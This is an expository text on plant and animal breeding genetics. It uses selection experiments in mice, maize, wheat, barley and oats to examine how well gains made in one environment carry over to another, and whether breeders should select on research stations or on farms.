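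Drift is a plausible explanation, but it would have had to be strong. Even the slowest upward replicate of 1973 achieved about 60% of the average response. In the two-diet experiment, the genetic correlation was 0.66 and genetic variation was similar on both diets, so a gain of 5 g on the full diet should have produced a gain of about 3 g on the poor one, but little or none appeared. Correlated responses vary more by chance than direct ones, but drift would still have had to produce the same asymmetry in two separate experiments.

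### Later experiments on mice

Replicate lines are the obvious way to settle the question, since chance should push them in different directions. In Denmark, Nielsen and Andersen (1987, *Selection for growth on normal and reduced protein diets in mice*) crossed eight populations, including wild mice, to get a varied stock. They then selected for growth from three to nine weeks of age on two diets, one with 19.3% protein and the other with 5.1%. Each diet had three lines selected for faster growth, three for slower growth and three unselected, with eight pairs of parents per line. After six generations, they split the offspring of every line between the two diets.

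The estimates of r were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.21 in the three replicates selected on normal protein, and 0.48, 0.55 and 0.52 in those selected on low protein. In theory the two sets should agree, but they don't. The replicates within each set agree closely, which drift would not easily explain. Nielsen and Andersen suggested that selection had changed the genetic quantities in a similar way in all the lines on the same diet. Their result also makes chance a less convincing explanation for Falconer's results in mice, although a low-protein diet is a different treatment from feed containing a lot of husk.

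An Australian experiment gave different results. In *Growth, efficiency and body composition of mice selected for post-weaning weight gain*, Hetzel and Nicholas (1986) selected one line on full feeding and another on a fixed ration of 83% of normal intake, each with its own unselected control line. After seven generations, the full-fed line gained 49% more weight than its control on full feeding and 12% more on the ration (not significant). The rationed line gained 37% more than its control on the ration and 12% more on full feeding. Weight gain at each feeding level therefore responded most to selection at that level, and the estimate of r was 0.28 ± 0.08.

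The table compares the three experiments after six or seven generations. The Nielsen and Andersen figures are differences between the upward and downward lines, calculated from their published means. The other figures show how far the selected mice exceeded unselected mice.

| Experiment | Diet during selection | Response on good diet (g) | Response on poor diet (g) | Carry-over | Average response (g) |
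|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falconer | Good | 2.26 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| Falconer | Poor | 1.55 | 3.07 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Hetzel and Nicholas | Good | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| Hetzel and Nicholas | Poor | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| Nielsen and Andersen | Good | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| Nielsen and Andersen | Poor | 2.7 | 6.4 | 0.43 | 4.5 |

By this measure, Falconer's lines look less strange at generation 7 than at the end. In all three experiments, more of the improvement carried over from the poor diet to the good one than the other way round. This asymmetry is not anomalous in itself, because carry-over is larger towards the environment with the larger genetic spread. A larger spread on full feeding could explain the Australian result, where the direct response on full feeding was more than twice that on the ration. It is a poor explanation for the Danish mice, whose direct responses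 were nearly equal, or for Falconer's, whose direct response was larger on the poor diet.

The last column shows mixed support for the advice to select in the worst conditions. Selection on the poor diet gave the better average in Falconer's experiment. In the Danish experiment, it was ahead by 0.8 g with a standard error of 0.8 g, so it may have had no real advantage. In the Australian experiment, selection on full feeding gave a clearly better average.

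### Selection and sensitivity to the environment

Falconer returned to the question in a 1990 review of seven published experiments on a fungus, mice, pigs and flour beetles. He was partly testing a rule that J. L. Jinks and V. Connolly had proposed in 1973, after selecting the fungus for growth rate at 20 and 30 °C. The rule concerns *environmental sensitivity*, the difference between a line's performance in the two environments divided by the same difference in unselected stock. This is the slope of the line's reaction norm, scaled so that the unselected population has a slope of 1.

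According to the *Jinks-Connolly rule*, selecting upwards in a poor environment or downwards in a good one reduces environmental sensitivity. Falconer called this antagonistic selection, because the breeder and the environment push the trait in opposite directions. Selecting upwards in a good environment or downwards in a poor one increases sensitivity.

Upward selection on a poor diet raises growth there by R and growth on the good diet by CR, so the gap between the diets narrows by R − CR. Upward selection on the good diet widens the gap by the corresponding amount. The rule therefore holds as long as carry-over is below 1 in both directions. It can fail when r is high and the genetic spread is much larger in one environment than in the other.

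Of the 42 selected lines in the review, 30 followed the rule. Falconer couldn't tell whether the 12 exceptions were real, since an error in measuring the unselected stock could have produced them. A weaker rule held in all 21 comparisons: sensitivity was lower after antagonistic selection than after selection in the same direction in the other environment. This requires only that the sum of the two direct responses exceed the sum of the two correlated responses. If selection intensity and heritability are the same in both environments, that is true whenever r is below 1.

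The effect can be large. In Yamada and Bell's experiment, flour beetles selected for heavy larvae on poor food had final sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.5 in the two replicates, compared with 1.0 and 1.1 for those selected on good food. Falconer also described a 1988 fruit-fly experiment by S. R. Thompson and S. K. Rook, who selected antagonistically in both directions at once. The flies had a mutation that reduces the number of facets in the eye, and warmth reduces the number further. Thompson and Rook bred flies with many facets at 25 °C with flies that had few at 20 °C. After 14 generations, sensitivity had fallen to 0.24 in males and 0.30 in females, while the average number of facets had hardly changed.

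The review supports Falconer's old advice less strongly for average performance than for flattening the reaction norm. Antagonistic selection changed the average more in 14 of the 21 comparisons and less in 5, with 2 ties. This difference is statistically significant if the comparisons are treated as independent (P = 0.039). Falconer had still recommended antagonistic selection in 1989, but he was left doubting whether the pattern was real because theory gives no reason to expect it.

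There are good reasons to doubt the pattern. Three of the comparisons are not independent, because they use the same three groups of beetles at different pairs of temperatures. Most of the advantage also comes from the mouse experiments, with 8 comparisons in favour and 1 against. The fungus, pigs and beetles together give 6 in favour and 4 against. The review does not include Hetzel and Nicholas's results in mice, which would have counted against the pattern.

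Falconer himself suggested that populations often respond unequally to upward and downward selection, which the theory ignores. In *Two-environment selection with inbreeding in Schizophyllum commune*, Connolly and Simchen (1973) found that the same species of fungus always responded more to selection for slow growth than for fast growth. They attributed this to harm from inbreeding and to stronger selection on the slow lines at the higher temperature.

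### Experiments that found no difference

Three other experiments in the review found no difference between direct and correlated responses, which would make r equal to 1. D. C. Dalton selected mice for growth on a normal diet and on one diluted with 70% cellulose. Y. I. Park and colleagues selected rats on normal, restricted and low-protein diets. In *Selection for efficiency of feed utilization in growing mice*, Yüksel, Hill and Roberts (1981) selected for weight gained per gram of food, with either unlimited food or a fixed intake. They detected no interaction for weight, weight gain or efficiency when they tested each line on the other regime.

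Geneticists disagree about how to interpret some of these experiments. Nielsen and Andersen listed the rat experiment among those in which animals had adapted to the diet on which they were selected, and Falconer himself had cited it in 1977 as evidence that growth on different diets is partly under separate genetic control. Nielsen and Andersen also wondered whether Yüksel, Hill and Roberts found no interaction because they selected for efficiency instead of growth, but noted that the two traits had a very high genetic correlation in that experiment.

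A change of diet therefore doesn't always produce a measurable loss. Falconer found a large interaction when the feed was diluted with indigestible fibre, but Dalton found none, so even the kind of restriction is a poor predictor of the result.

### Maize selected at eight latitudes

All these experiments used laboratory or penned populations and two or three artificial environments. Choquette, Holland and colleagues (2023) ran a comparable test on maize in the open field, reported in *Environment-specific selection alters flowering-time plasticity and results in pervasive pleiotropic responses*. They crossed seven tropical lines to make one population and sowed 10,000 plants from it at each of eight sites between 18° and 43° north. Tropical maize flowers far too late in the north, so at every site they kept the 500 earliest-flowering plants and let them interbreed. They did the same with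 the offspring the following season, then grew all eight lineages together at all eight sites for two years.

Drift should matter much less here than in the mice, because each generation had hundreds of parents. The experimenters checked this at two of the sites by breeding from plants chosen at random. At one site the random populations didn't change significantly. At the other they flowered slightly later, whereas selection was making plants flower earlier.

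After two generations, every selected lineage flowered between one and seven days earlier than the original population on average across the sites, so much of the improvement was general. To measure the local part, Choquette and colleagues removed the average effect of each selection site and each test site, then compared lineages tested where they had been selected with lineages tested elsewhere. Selecting at the test site brought female flowering forward by an extra 13 growing degree days (the sum of daily warmth above a minimum temperature) per generation. This is a little under a day, and about 30% of the average gain.

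Of the weather and light conditions the experimenters examined, only day length had a consistently large effect. Days longer than about 14 hours delay flowering in this maize, but days never got that long during the sensitive stage at the three southernmost sites. Lineages selected at the five northern sites lost between 40% and 53% of their sensitivity to day length. In the southern lineages, the change in sensitivity ranged from a 3% loss to a 16% increase, although they too had come to flower earlier under short days. The southern lineages therefore kept most of their long-day delay when grown in the north.

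## Why the best line in one environment is not the best in another

The maize selected in the south still flowered late under long days because the genes that cause the delay have little effect when days are short. Southern plants with and without those genes flowered at about the same time, so breeding from the earliest plants did not remove the genes. For a breeder who selects on a station, the three groups of genes Falconer distinguished in his mice correspond to *station-only*, *farm-only* and *shared* genes.

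### How the three groups determine r

Suppose that 13 genes affect the yield of a wheat population: three station-only, three farm-only and seven shared. Each has a good and a poor variant, equally common among the breeder's lines. A line with the good variant yields 0.2 tonnes per hectare more wherever that gene acts, and lines inherit the genes independently. Each gene then adds the same amount to the genetic variance in any environment where it acts, and only the shared genes add to the covariance between environments. Ten genes act in each place, so

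r = 7/√(10 × 10) = 0.7

If the breeder keeps the best fifth of the lines, using trials accurate enough to show each line's exact genetic value on the station, the good variants of the ten genes that act there rise in frequency from 50% to about 72%. Yield improves by 0.44 tonnes per hectare on the station and, through the seven shared genes, by 0.31 tonnes on farms. The good variants of the farm-only genes stay at 50%, apart from chance changes. If the breeder continues until every line has all ten good variants, the total gain is 1.0 tonne on the station and 0.7 tonnes on farms. The farm-only genes could still add 0.3 tonnes, but station trials can't help the breeder select their good variants because the lines no longer differ in the genes that act there.

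Falconer squared his r of 0.66 and concluded that 44% of the genetic variance in growth was common to the two diets. The square is the proportion of genetic variance on one diet that a breeder could predict from genetic values on the other. In a model like the wheat example, the proportion due to shared genes is r itself, which would be 66% in the mice.

Falconer's scheme leaves out genes whose effect reverses between environments. If two of the seven shared genes raised yield on the station but lowered it on farms, r would fall to (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. Selection on the station would then favor the variants of those two genes that lower farm yield, and the first round would improve farm yield by only 0.13 tonnes.

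### Why a gene may matter in only one place

A gene's effect on growth can depend on which resource is scarce. *Cereal progenitors differ in stand harvest characteristics from related wild grasses* notes that light is the most limiting resource where a crop has enough water and nutrients. Under those conditions, genes for height and leaf area affect how much a plant grows, while a gene that helps roots find nitrogen matters little. That gene may matter more on a poor, thinly sown field.

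Cossani and Sadras (2021), in *Symmetric response to competition in binary mixtures of cultivars*, grew four Australian wheats, released between 1969 and 2015, in alternate rows. The older wheats were better at competing for light. In dense, fertilised plots, a wheat gained about 0.36% in yield for each year it was older than its neighbour. In plots with half as many plants and no added nitrogen, the gain was 0.07%, with a standard error of 0.06%. The genetic differences between the wheats therefore had almost no effect in these plots, presumably because sparse, underfed plants shade each other less.

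Energy that an organism puts into milk or grain is also unavailable for storing fat, growing roots or resisting infection. Falconer's poor-diet mice, for example, were leaner than his full-diet mice. Fat takes more energy to make than lean tissue, so a leaner mouse can grow more on the same short ration. Leanness brought no extra growth on the full diet, so Falconer counted it, along with less wasteful feeding, among the effects of genes that act only on the poor diet.

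A similar trade-off may exist between yield and health. In a clean, well-fed herd, a cow with weaker defences against disease may give more milk and suffer no harm, but on a farm with more disease she may lose more milk to illness than she gained. *Genetic correlations and their dependence on environmental similarity* (Schou, Hoffmann and Kristensen, 2019) reports that some fertility and disease traits in cattle are genetically correlated with production, often unfavourably.

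*Evidence for the resource allocation model*, from the Dutch agricultural education site Groen Kennisnet, supports the idea with mice that grew best at the protein level on which breeders had selected them. This is weak evidence for a trade-off, because genes that affect growth on only one diet could produce the same result without diverting resources.

A gene that makes plants flower early can be an advantage in one environment and a disadvantage in another. Early plants can fill their grain before a summer drought, but they lose weeks of growth where the season is long and wet. *Natural Selection Towards Wild-Type in Composite Cross Populations of Winter Wheat* notes that genetically diverse wheat populations grown across France diverged in the timing of their development. Growers harvest and resow the seed of such populations each year, so plants whose timing suits the site can leave more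 offspring without anyone choosing them.

Disease resistance is the simplest example of a trait whose genes can raise yield on the farm but not in the trial. A gene for mildew resistance adds nothing to yield in a trial without mildew. Selection for yield in that trial leaves the gene's frequency to chance, or reduces it if resistance lowers yield when mildew is absent. Resistance can also be specific to one strain of a disease. In the small weed *Arabidopsis thaliana*, Wuest, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing plant group productivity through latent genetic variation for cooperation*, found a gene variant associated with resistance to a particular strain of downy mildew. The variant's benefit could go undetected in a trial with a different strain.

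### Neighbours as part of the environment

A wheat plant's neighbours affect its supply of light, water and nutrients, just as soil and weather do. In a farmer's field of a modern variety, the neighbours are nearly identical to it, but in a breeder's early generations they may be very different or too far away to affect it.

Donald (1968), in *The breeding of crop ideotypes*, argued that a good crop plant should be a weak competitor for its size. A tall, leafy plant gets more light by shading its neighbours, but in a field of identical plants its neighbours also shade it, so all of them put material into stems and leaves and none gains an advantage. Donald's ideal wheat had a single short, strong stem, a few small upright leaves and a large ear. He predicted that varieties which compete well against others would yield poorly in pure stands, and that varieties which do well at low density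 would do poorly at high density.

The Australian wheats fit his prediction about competition. The 1969 wheat yielded 17% more beside the 2015 wheat than in a pure stand, while the 2015 wheat yielded 13% less beside the 1969 one. The trend across the four wheats implies that the oldest yields about 28% less than the newest in pure stands. In alternate rows, the gap is only about 3% after adjustment for the effect of neighbours. A breeder who compared the two in alternate rows would therefore miss most of the newer wheat's advantage.

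Weiner (2019), in *Looking in the wrong direction for higher yielding crop genotypes*, concludes that breeders have raised yields by producing plants that are less fit as individuals. Earlier farmers may have selected for individual fitness instead. Cossani and Sadras explain that until the end of the eighteenth century, farmers measured yield as seeds harvested per seed sown, which favoured tall, branching, competitive plants.

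A single gene can make different lines best in different environments. *Uncovering the genetic basis of competitiveness and the potential for cooperation* (Biernaskie, Garzón-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) compared tall *Arabidopsis* plants with nearly identical plants that carried a dwarfing variant. With one plant to a pot, the dwarfs produced 13 fewer seed pods, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36 fewer to 10 more. With four identical plants to a pot, the dwarfs produced 23.5 more pods in total, with an interval from 7 to 40 more. Selecting the most productive lone plants would therefore do little or nothing to help breeders find a variant that raises a group's output, and might discard it.

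Wuest and colleagues searched for such variants without deciding in advance what a good plant should look like. They grew 98 *Arabidopsis* genotypes, each beside a copy of itself and beside ten different competitors, and found the variant associated with mildew resistance by looking for genotypes that did better beside their own copies than expected from their general vigour. At the highest density, uniform stands with the variant produced 15% more plant material than stands without it, while individual plants with it produced 4% less among competitors. Plants with the variant also put a smaller share of their growth into roots. Unlike in the dwarfing comparison, the genotypes differed in many other genes, so another gene nearby could be responsible.

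Donald's prediction about density has less support. In the experiment by Wuest and colleagues, vigorous genotypes generally did well both beside their own copies and among competitors. The trade-off appeared only as a departure from that trend. ScienceNordic describes a similar pattern in a trial by Weiner and colleagues, who grew 35 kinds of wheat in China, each alone and in a mixture. Strong individual performance went with a high yield for the whole field, but only up to a point.

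Direct comparisons of widely spaced plants and dense stands also tend to give positive but modest correlations. For switchgrass, a tall grass grown for its biomass, *Genomic prediction of regional-scale performance in switchgrass (Panicum virgatum)* lists correlations from earlier work of 0.24, 0.27, more than 0.50 and 0.58. If these were calculated from measured weights without correcting for error, the genetic correlations are higher. Wide spacing also magnifies the genetic differences between plants, so, like Hammond's rich pasture, it makes candidates easier to tell apart but makes it less certain that their differences matter on the farm.

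Some breeders think it is worth selecting plants in an environment that differs from the target. In *Wheat Landraces Are Better Qualified as Potential Gene Pools*, Ninou, Mylonas and colleagues (2014) compared six Greek landraces, which are traditional varieties maintained by farmers, with a commercial variety. All six yielded much less than the commercial variety in dense stands, but two yielded 58% and 73% more when plants were a metre apart. They concluded that competition in the dense stands had hidden high-yielding plants within the landraces, and that breeders should look for them at wide spacing.

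The reversal may not be due to spacing alone, because the dense and spaced trials also took place in different years. A landrace is a mixture of genotypes, so its plants competed with genetically different neighbours in the dense plots, while those of the commercial variety did not. The two landraces that overtook the commercial variety were also bread wheats, whereas it was a durum wheat. The real test of selection at wide spacing would be to grow the chosen plants' descendants as uniform crops, which was not part of the experiment.

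Competition can mislead livestock breeders too, as when hens share a cage.

### Plasticity

A single genotype can produce quite different plants depending on conditions such as day length, temperature, nutrients or shade. This built-in response is called *plasticity*. Tropical maize, for example, flowers later when days are long. *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* reports that wheat plants put a larger share of their growth into roots when they are sown more densely.

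Lines can change rank between environments only if they differ in plasticity. Modern wheats, for example, grow fewer extra roots beside a neighbour than old landraces do, according to *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat*. A trial with isolated plants would not show this difference.

A plant can behave differently in a trial and on a farm without representing the difference between them. Leaves absorb red light and reflect much of the far-red, so light near other plants contains relatively little red. A pigment in the plant changes form with the ratio of red to far-red light, and this alters the activity of genes that control stem growth. The same chain of reactions occurs on a research station, on a farm or under a coloured lamp.

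Breeders can use simulated shade to provoke a response that an ordinary test of single plants would miss. Golan (2022) examined wheat under simulated shade in *Exploring the trade‐off between individual fitness and community performance*. According to the Global Plant Council's *How does the social behavior of wheat plants influence grain production*, the researchers think traits measured this way could better explain how wheat performs as a crop.

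### Why r falls as environments diverge

As two environments become less alike, more genes affect performance in only one of them. In the wheat example, replacing one shared gene with a station-only gene and a farm-only gene lowers r from 0.7 to 0.6. Larger differences can also cause responses that were absent before. Schou and colleagues give the example of extreme temperatures that trigger a resting phase, which changes an organism's metabolism and stress tolerance. Genes that control the resting phase would not affect performance at ordinary temperatures.

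Schou and colleagues tested whether r falls in practice by collecting 310 estimates of it from 49 studies of cattle. They measured the distance between two environments by the difference in the animals' average performance, and also checked whether the environments had the same type of climate. For milk, fat and protein yield, and for growth, r fell as the difference in average performance grew. For milk and fat yield, r was also lower between climates than within one. Only two of the 310 estimates were negative, so complete reversals seem rare even between quite different conditions.

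The pattern did not appear for reproduction, body form, physiology or signs of disease. Schou and colleagues had about as much data on these traits as on milk, so a lack of data is probably not the reason. They suspected that breeders had selected these traits less strongly, but admitted that this would not explain why the correlations were so high. Average performance is also a crude measure of the distance between environments, since heat and poor feed can reduce milk yield by the same amount but involve different genes.

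### Why r differs between populations and over time

An estimate of r depends on the population as well as on the pair of environments, because how much a gene contributes to the variance depends on how common its variants are. A gene contributes most when its two variants are equally common, and nothing when every candidate has the same variant. In the table, the 13 genes and their effects stay the same, and only the frequency of the good variants changes.

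| Population | Station-only genes, good variant | Farm-only genes, good variant | Shared genes, good variant | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting population | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| After long selection on the station | 90% | 50% | 90% | 0.57 |
| Shared genes already improved | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Local genes already improved | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0.87 |

An estimate of r from one of these populations could be badly wrong for another, even if the data were perfect and the farms had not changed. Long selection on the station lowers r here because it uses up variation in the genes that affect performance in both environments, but not in those that affect performance only on the farm. Crossing in new parents can change r again by restoring variation.

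Selecting in both environments would also tend to lower r, because the shared genes would be under selection in both places and would lose their variation fastest. Schou and colleagues expect the opposite within the conditions a population commonly meets. Following Via and Lande, they argue that selection under those conditions favours gene variants with stable effects and so keeps r high, while r with unfamiliar environments stays lower. The falling correlations for milk yield fit their account, but they would also appear if cattle needed different genes in hot and cool climates. The 310 estimates compare environments and do not follow the same herds through generations of selection, so they cannot show whether selection raised or lowered r.

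## Crop varieties selected on research stations and grown on farms

Crop breeders can test how well yields in a rich environment predict yields in a poor one by sowing the same lines in both. For *Environment of selection for grain yield in low fertilizer input barley*, Edelbauer, Gretzmacher and Sinebo (2002) grew 26 barley genotypes at Holetta in Ethiopia for two years, each with and without nitrogen fertiliser and with and without phosphorus. Plots with both nutrients averaged 3.03 tonnes per hectare, while plots with neither averaged 79% less, or about 0.64 tonnes.

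Heritability was 0.78 in both conditions, so the two values of h cancel in Falconer's ratio and CR/R equals the genetic correlation, r, which was 0.77. A breeder selecting on fertilised plots could therefore expect 77% of the improvement on unfertilised land that direct selection there would bring, and the same holds in the other direction. This figure is a prediction from the formula, and checking it would require selecting lines by each method and growing them again. Most of the field studies below also make a prediction without testing it.

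When only nitrogen varied, the loss was small. Selecting with nitrogen was 98% as efficient as direct selection for land without it, and selecting without nitrogen was 90% as efficient as direct selection for land with it. The heritabilities were 0.82 with nitrogen and 0.75 without, so both percentages imply an r of about 0.94. Edelbauer and colleagues therefore thought it reasonable to test large numbers of lines with full fertiliser and then test the few best ones with and without it.

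In the barley, carry-over also depends on the unit of measurement. Genetic differences between lines were smaller in kilograms on the poorest plots, but larger as a percentage of the average yield. A gain made on fertilised plots would therefore shrink on unfertilised land by more than 23% if measured in kilograms, but by less than 23% if measured as a percentage of the local yield.

### Wheat, maize and sorghum

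Results varied much more in a French study of winter wheat. Brancourt-Hulmel, Heumez and colleagues (2005), in *Indirect versus Direct Selection of Winter Wheat for Low-Input or High-Input Levels*, tested 270 bred lines, 11 parents and three standard varieties at three research sites in 1998 and 1999. They combined two levels of nitrogen with two levels of fungicide. They had too little seed to test every combination, so they ran ten experiments, each with one treatment at one site in one year.

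Between pairs of these experiments, r for yield ranged from 0.10 to 0.95. The efficiency of indirect selection ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, so selecting in one experiment to improve yield in another was never better than selecting in the second directly, even though heritability varied from 0.18 to 0.90. Because h was more than twice as high in the most heritable experiment as in the least heritable one, r between those two must have been below 0.45 for selection in the first to be no better than direct selection in the second. Grain nitrogen content was much more consistent across experiments, with r between 0.78 and 0.98.

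Brancourt-Hulmel and colleagues concluded that breeders who want wheat for low-input farms should include low-input trials. The advice is sensible, but the low correlations have more than one cause, because the experiments differed in site and season as well as in treatment. The comparison also overstates the advantage of direct selection. A trial in one field in 1998 is the best guide to yields in that field in 1998, but farmers need varieties for later seasons. In practice, breeders must rely on low-input trials from earlier years, which also have an r below 1 with the farmer's next harvest.

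In *Efficiency of high-nitrogen selection environments for improving maize for low-nitrogen target environments*, Bänziger, Betran and Lafitte (1997) analysed 14 maize trials from 1986 to 1995 at the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) in Mexico. The centre grew the maize with no nitrogen fertiliser and with 200 kg per hectare. Heritability was on average 29% lower without nitrogen, because the genetic differences were smaller. At that ratio, Falconer's formula favours selecting at high nitrogen if r, the genetic correlation between the two nitrogen levels, is above about 0.84.

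The correlation between yields at high and low nitrogen was usually positive, but it fell as the yield loss from lack of nitrogen grew. When the loss exceeded 43%, selecting at high nitrogen was predicted to be significantly less efficient for improving yield at low nitrogen than selecting at low nitrogen. Breeders can therefore use the yield loss to decide where to select before they have estimated the correlation.

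Menkir and Ejeta (2003), in *Selection for grain yield in sorghum under moisture and nutrient stress environments*, compared 57 unselected sorghum lines on fertile and infertile soil, and with and without irrigation. Genetic variance and heritability did not differ significantly between the good and poor conditions. Selection in good conditions was therefore not clearly more accurate, and because yields in good and poor conditions were imperfectly correlated, selecting directly under stress was more efficient for both kinds of stress. Selecting on combined yields from a good and a poor environment worked fairly well, as at least five of the chosen lines were among the best ten in each. About two would be expected by chance, though some of the overlap arises because the combined yield includes the yield from each environment.

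### Oats under three kinds of stress

Bänziger's 43% rule doesn't extend to other crops and stresses. Atlin and Frey (1989), in *Predicting the relative effectiveness of direct versus indirect selection for oat yield*, grew 116 random oat lines in Iowa in soil short of phosphorus, in soil short of nitrogen, and in late sowings that exposed the crop to summer heat. They paired each stress with a comparable trial without it. All three stresses cut yield by more than half, but the correlation between stressed and unstressed yields differed widely from one stress to another.

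| Stress | Yield loss | h² without stress | h² under stress | r | CR/R under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low phosphorus | 54% | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.52 ± 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Low nitrogen | 56% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.08 ± 0.16 | 1.09 |
| Late sowing | 62% | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.06 ± 0.24 | 0.12 |

For low nitrogen, the ratio of 1.09 treats r as 1, its highest possible value, so selecting on well-fertilised land was at least as good as selecting on the poor soil. The same was nearly true for the Ethiopian barley when only nitrogen varied. For low phosphorus, selecting directly on the poor soil should give more than twice the response of selecting on well-fertilised land. Heritability was higher on the low-phosphorus soil, which removes the usual reason for preferring good land, though the confidence intervals of the two heritability estimates overlap.

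Almost none of the improvement from selecting in early-sown trials would carry over to late sowing. Heritability was four times as high in the early-sown trials, so a breeder relying only on heritability would have chosen the wrong environment. Early-maturing lines escape the worst heat, which explains much of the poor carryover. Differences in maturity accounted for about 55% of the genetic variation in late-sown yield. The estimated genetic correlation (r) between early- and late-sown yield may be too low, because the early and late trials at each site were in different years and Atlin and Frey could not remove the effect of the year.

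The oats also provided one of the few field experiments in which researchers selected lines and then measured the result. In *Selecting Oat Lines for Yield in Low-Productivity Environments*, Atlin and Frey (1990) chose lines by their yield in poor, medium or rich environments and then grew the chosen lines in all three. The correlation between yields in rich and poor environments was 0.59, and heritability was higher in the rich ones.

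With little replication, selecting in the medium environments gave the largest gain in the poor ones. With more replication, selecting in the poor environments was best, as expected from the effect of replication on h. The formula correctly predicted the best selection environment in both cases. This supports the formula for a single round of selection among finished lines, but can't show whether its predictions would hold over several generations of crossing.

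Together, these crops don't support a general rule that heritability is low on poor land. Dawson (2008) describes the usual expectation that genetic variance falls and error variance may rise as yields drop. Both happened in the French wheat at low nitrogen. In the Mexican maize, genetic variance fell but error variance stayed about the same. In the Ethiopian barley, both variances fell and heritability did not change.

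### The argument for selecting in poor conditions

The breeder Salvatore Ceccarelli, who worked on barley for dry areas at the research centre ICARDA in Syria, has argued for decades that breeders should select where farmers grow the crop. In *Efficiency of Plant Breeding* (2015), he writes that correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 are common between high-yielding breeding nurseries and low-yielding farms, citing *A comparison of formal and participatory breeding approaches using selection theory* (Atlin, Cooper and Bjørnstad, 2001). At those correlations, h, the square root of heritability, would have to be five to ten times as high on the station as on the farm for selection on the station to work as well.

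That is possible only if heritability on the farm is below 0.04 when r = 0.2, or below 0.01 when r = 0.1. But the fertiliser trials described above mostly gave much higher correlations, so the argument depends on whether farms differ from stations in more than fertiliser.

Ceccarelli cites N. W. Simmonds in support of direct selection. Simmonds argued in 1991 that breeders who keep the highest yielders at a rich site will tend, intentionally or not, to keep lines whose reaction norms have steep slopes. These lines lose the most yield in poor conditions.

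A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Let a be a line's genetic value at a site halfway between station and farm, and let b be how far its slope exceeds the average slope. If the station yields d tonnes more than the halfway site and the farm yields d tonnes less, the line's genetic value is a + bd on the station and a − bd on the farm. If a and b vary independently, then

r = (σa² − d²σb²)/(σa² + d²σb²)

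If σa is 0.3 tonnes per hectare and σb is 0.15, r is 0.6 when station and farm yields are two tonnes per hectare apart (d = 1). When they are four tonnes apart, r is zero, because selection on the station favours level and slope equally and their effects cancel on the farm. At wider gaps, r is negative. Simmonds's simulations also produced interactions large enough to reduce the correlated response to zero.

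Simmonds concluded that testing finished varieties on poor land is not enough. By then the breeder has already discarded most of the lines whose yields change little between poor and good environments, so selection in the poor environment has to continue throughout the programme. He also said that the orderly experiments needed to test this did not yet exist.

The weak point in Simmonds's argument is the assumption that a line's level (a) and slope (b) are independent. If moving between sites only changes the scale of yields, the lines with the highest level also have the steepest slopes, and r stays at 1 however far apart the sites are. The argument therefore depends on whether some lines combine a flat slope with a good yield on poor land, which breeders can learn only from trials.

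Ceccarelli, Grando and Hamblin (1992), in *Relationship between barley grain yield measured in low- and high-yielding environments*, compared large numbers of barley genotypes across seasons that they grouped by average yield. They concluded that the gene variants that give high yield in poor conditions are at least partly different from those that give high yield in good conditions. They expected selection in high-yielding environments to have no effect, or a negative one, in low-yielding environments, and suggested this as a reason why varieties bred under good conditions had made little difference to low-yielding farms.

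Selection could plausibly produce no response, as the late-sown oats show. A negative response is harder to support, because every yield correlation in the French wheat and most in the Mexican maize were positive. In 2015, Ceccarelli mistakenly treated crossover interactions as cases where r is negative, but many pairs of lines can change rank while r is well above zero.

Which farms need separate selection depends on the yield level at which rankings cross. Rankings did not cross in trials of two-row barley in Canada, but even the poorest environment there yielded nearly 3 tonnes per hectare, and the best yielded only 1.8 times as much. Supporters of direct selection found that result unsurprising, which implies that they place the crossing below about 3 tonnes. By that standard, the choice of selection environment should matter for the unfertilised plots at Holetta, which yielded well below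 that level, at 0.64 tonnes.

Selection on poor land can also raise yields on good land. Lafitte and Banziger (1997), in *Maize population improvement for low soil N*, describe five rounds of selection at low nitrogen for yield and several traits that should help maize cope with the shortage. Yield rose by 84 kg per hectare a year at low nitrogen and by 120 kg at high nitrogen. The gain at high nitrogen was therefore 1.4 times as large in kilograms, but only about half as large in percentage terms. The study had no matching population selected at high nitrogen, so it cannot show whether selecting at low or high nitrogen would have been better for well-fertilised farms.

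Ceccarelli also presents evidence on which varieties farmers choose to grow. Syria's official breeding programme released eight barley varieties between 1978 and 2004, and farmers adopted two of them, on less than 10% of the area. In Algeria, farmers adopted 2 of 16 released barley varieties, and both were purified landraces. Dryland farmers also grew three barleys on 10,000 to 50,000 hectares after they had been rejected in official trials in Syria.

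These figures show that official trials can be poor predictors of what farmers want, but yield is only one reason to adopt a variety. Ceccarelli mentions a study that listed 15 criteria farmers use, and notes that seed of a new variety is often unavailable. In the programme he uses for comparison, farmers had adopted 93 barleys by 2011. That programme moved the trials to farmers' fields and also let farmers choose the lines, so either change could explain its success.

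### One programme for many environments

CIMMYT's international wheat programme bred for *wide adaptation*, meaning that one set of varieties should perform well across many countries. The agronomist Norman Borlaug grew alternate generations in the irrigated desert of north-western Mexico and in the cool central highlands. Plants had to do well under different day lengths and diseases to survive both rounds of selection. According to *Retrospective Quantitative Genetic Analysis and Genomic Prediction of Global Wheat Yields*, the programme now tests yield in three stages at Ciudad Obregón, in the same desert, and uses the site to imitate growing conditions from around the world.

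A desert station suits this purpose because the breeders control the water. They can irrigate fully to measure yield potential or withhold water to imitate drought, so the strategy includes some selection under stress. But it leaves out the soil, weeds and husbandry of the farms.

A single programme can also select harder. If a centre can test 1,000 lines and wants ten good ones for each of five regions, one programme for all five would keep the best 1%, for a selection intensity of about 2.67. Five separate programmes would test 200 lines each and keep the best 5%, for an intensity of 2.06. If heritabilities are equal, the single programme produces more gain in a region whenever the correlation r between its trials and that region is above 2.06/2.67 = 0.77. The correlation in the Ethiopian barley was also 0.77, so a breeder there might have gained nothing by splitting the work.

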